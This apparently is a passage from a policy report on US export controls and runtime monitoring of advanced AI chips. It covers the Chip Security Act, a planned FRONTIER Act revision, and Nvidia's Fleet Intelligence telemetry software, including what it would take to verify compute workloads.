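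The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Congress was also considering rules on what developers do with their chips. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models.

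Nvidia's commitment comes closest to runtime monitoring. On 30 November, the company announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server reads the GPU's telemetry and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The readings include utilisation, temperature and power draw, which are among the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training.

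Nvidia requires the software so it can confirm the chips' identity and location, not to check what they compute. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. To check workloads with it, someone would have to collect declarations from the operators, compare them with the telemetry, and protect the telemetry from an owner who controls the server.
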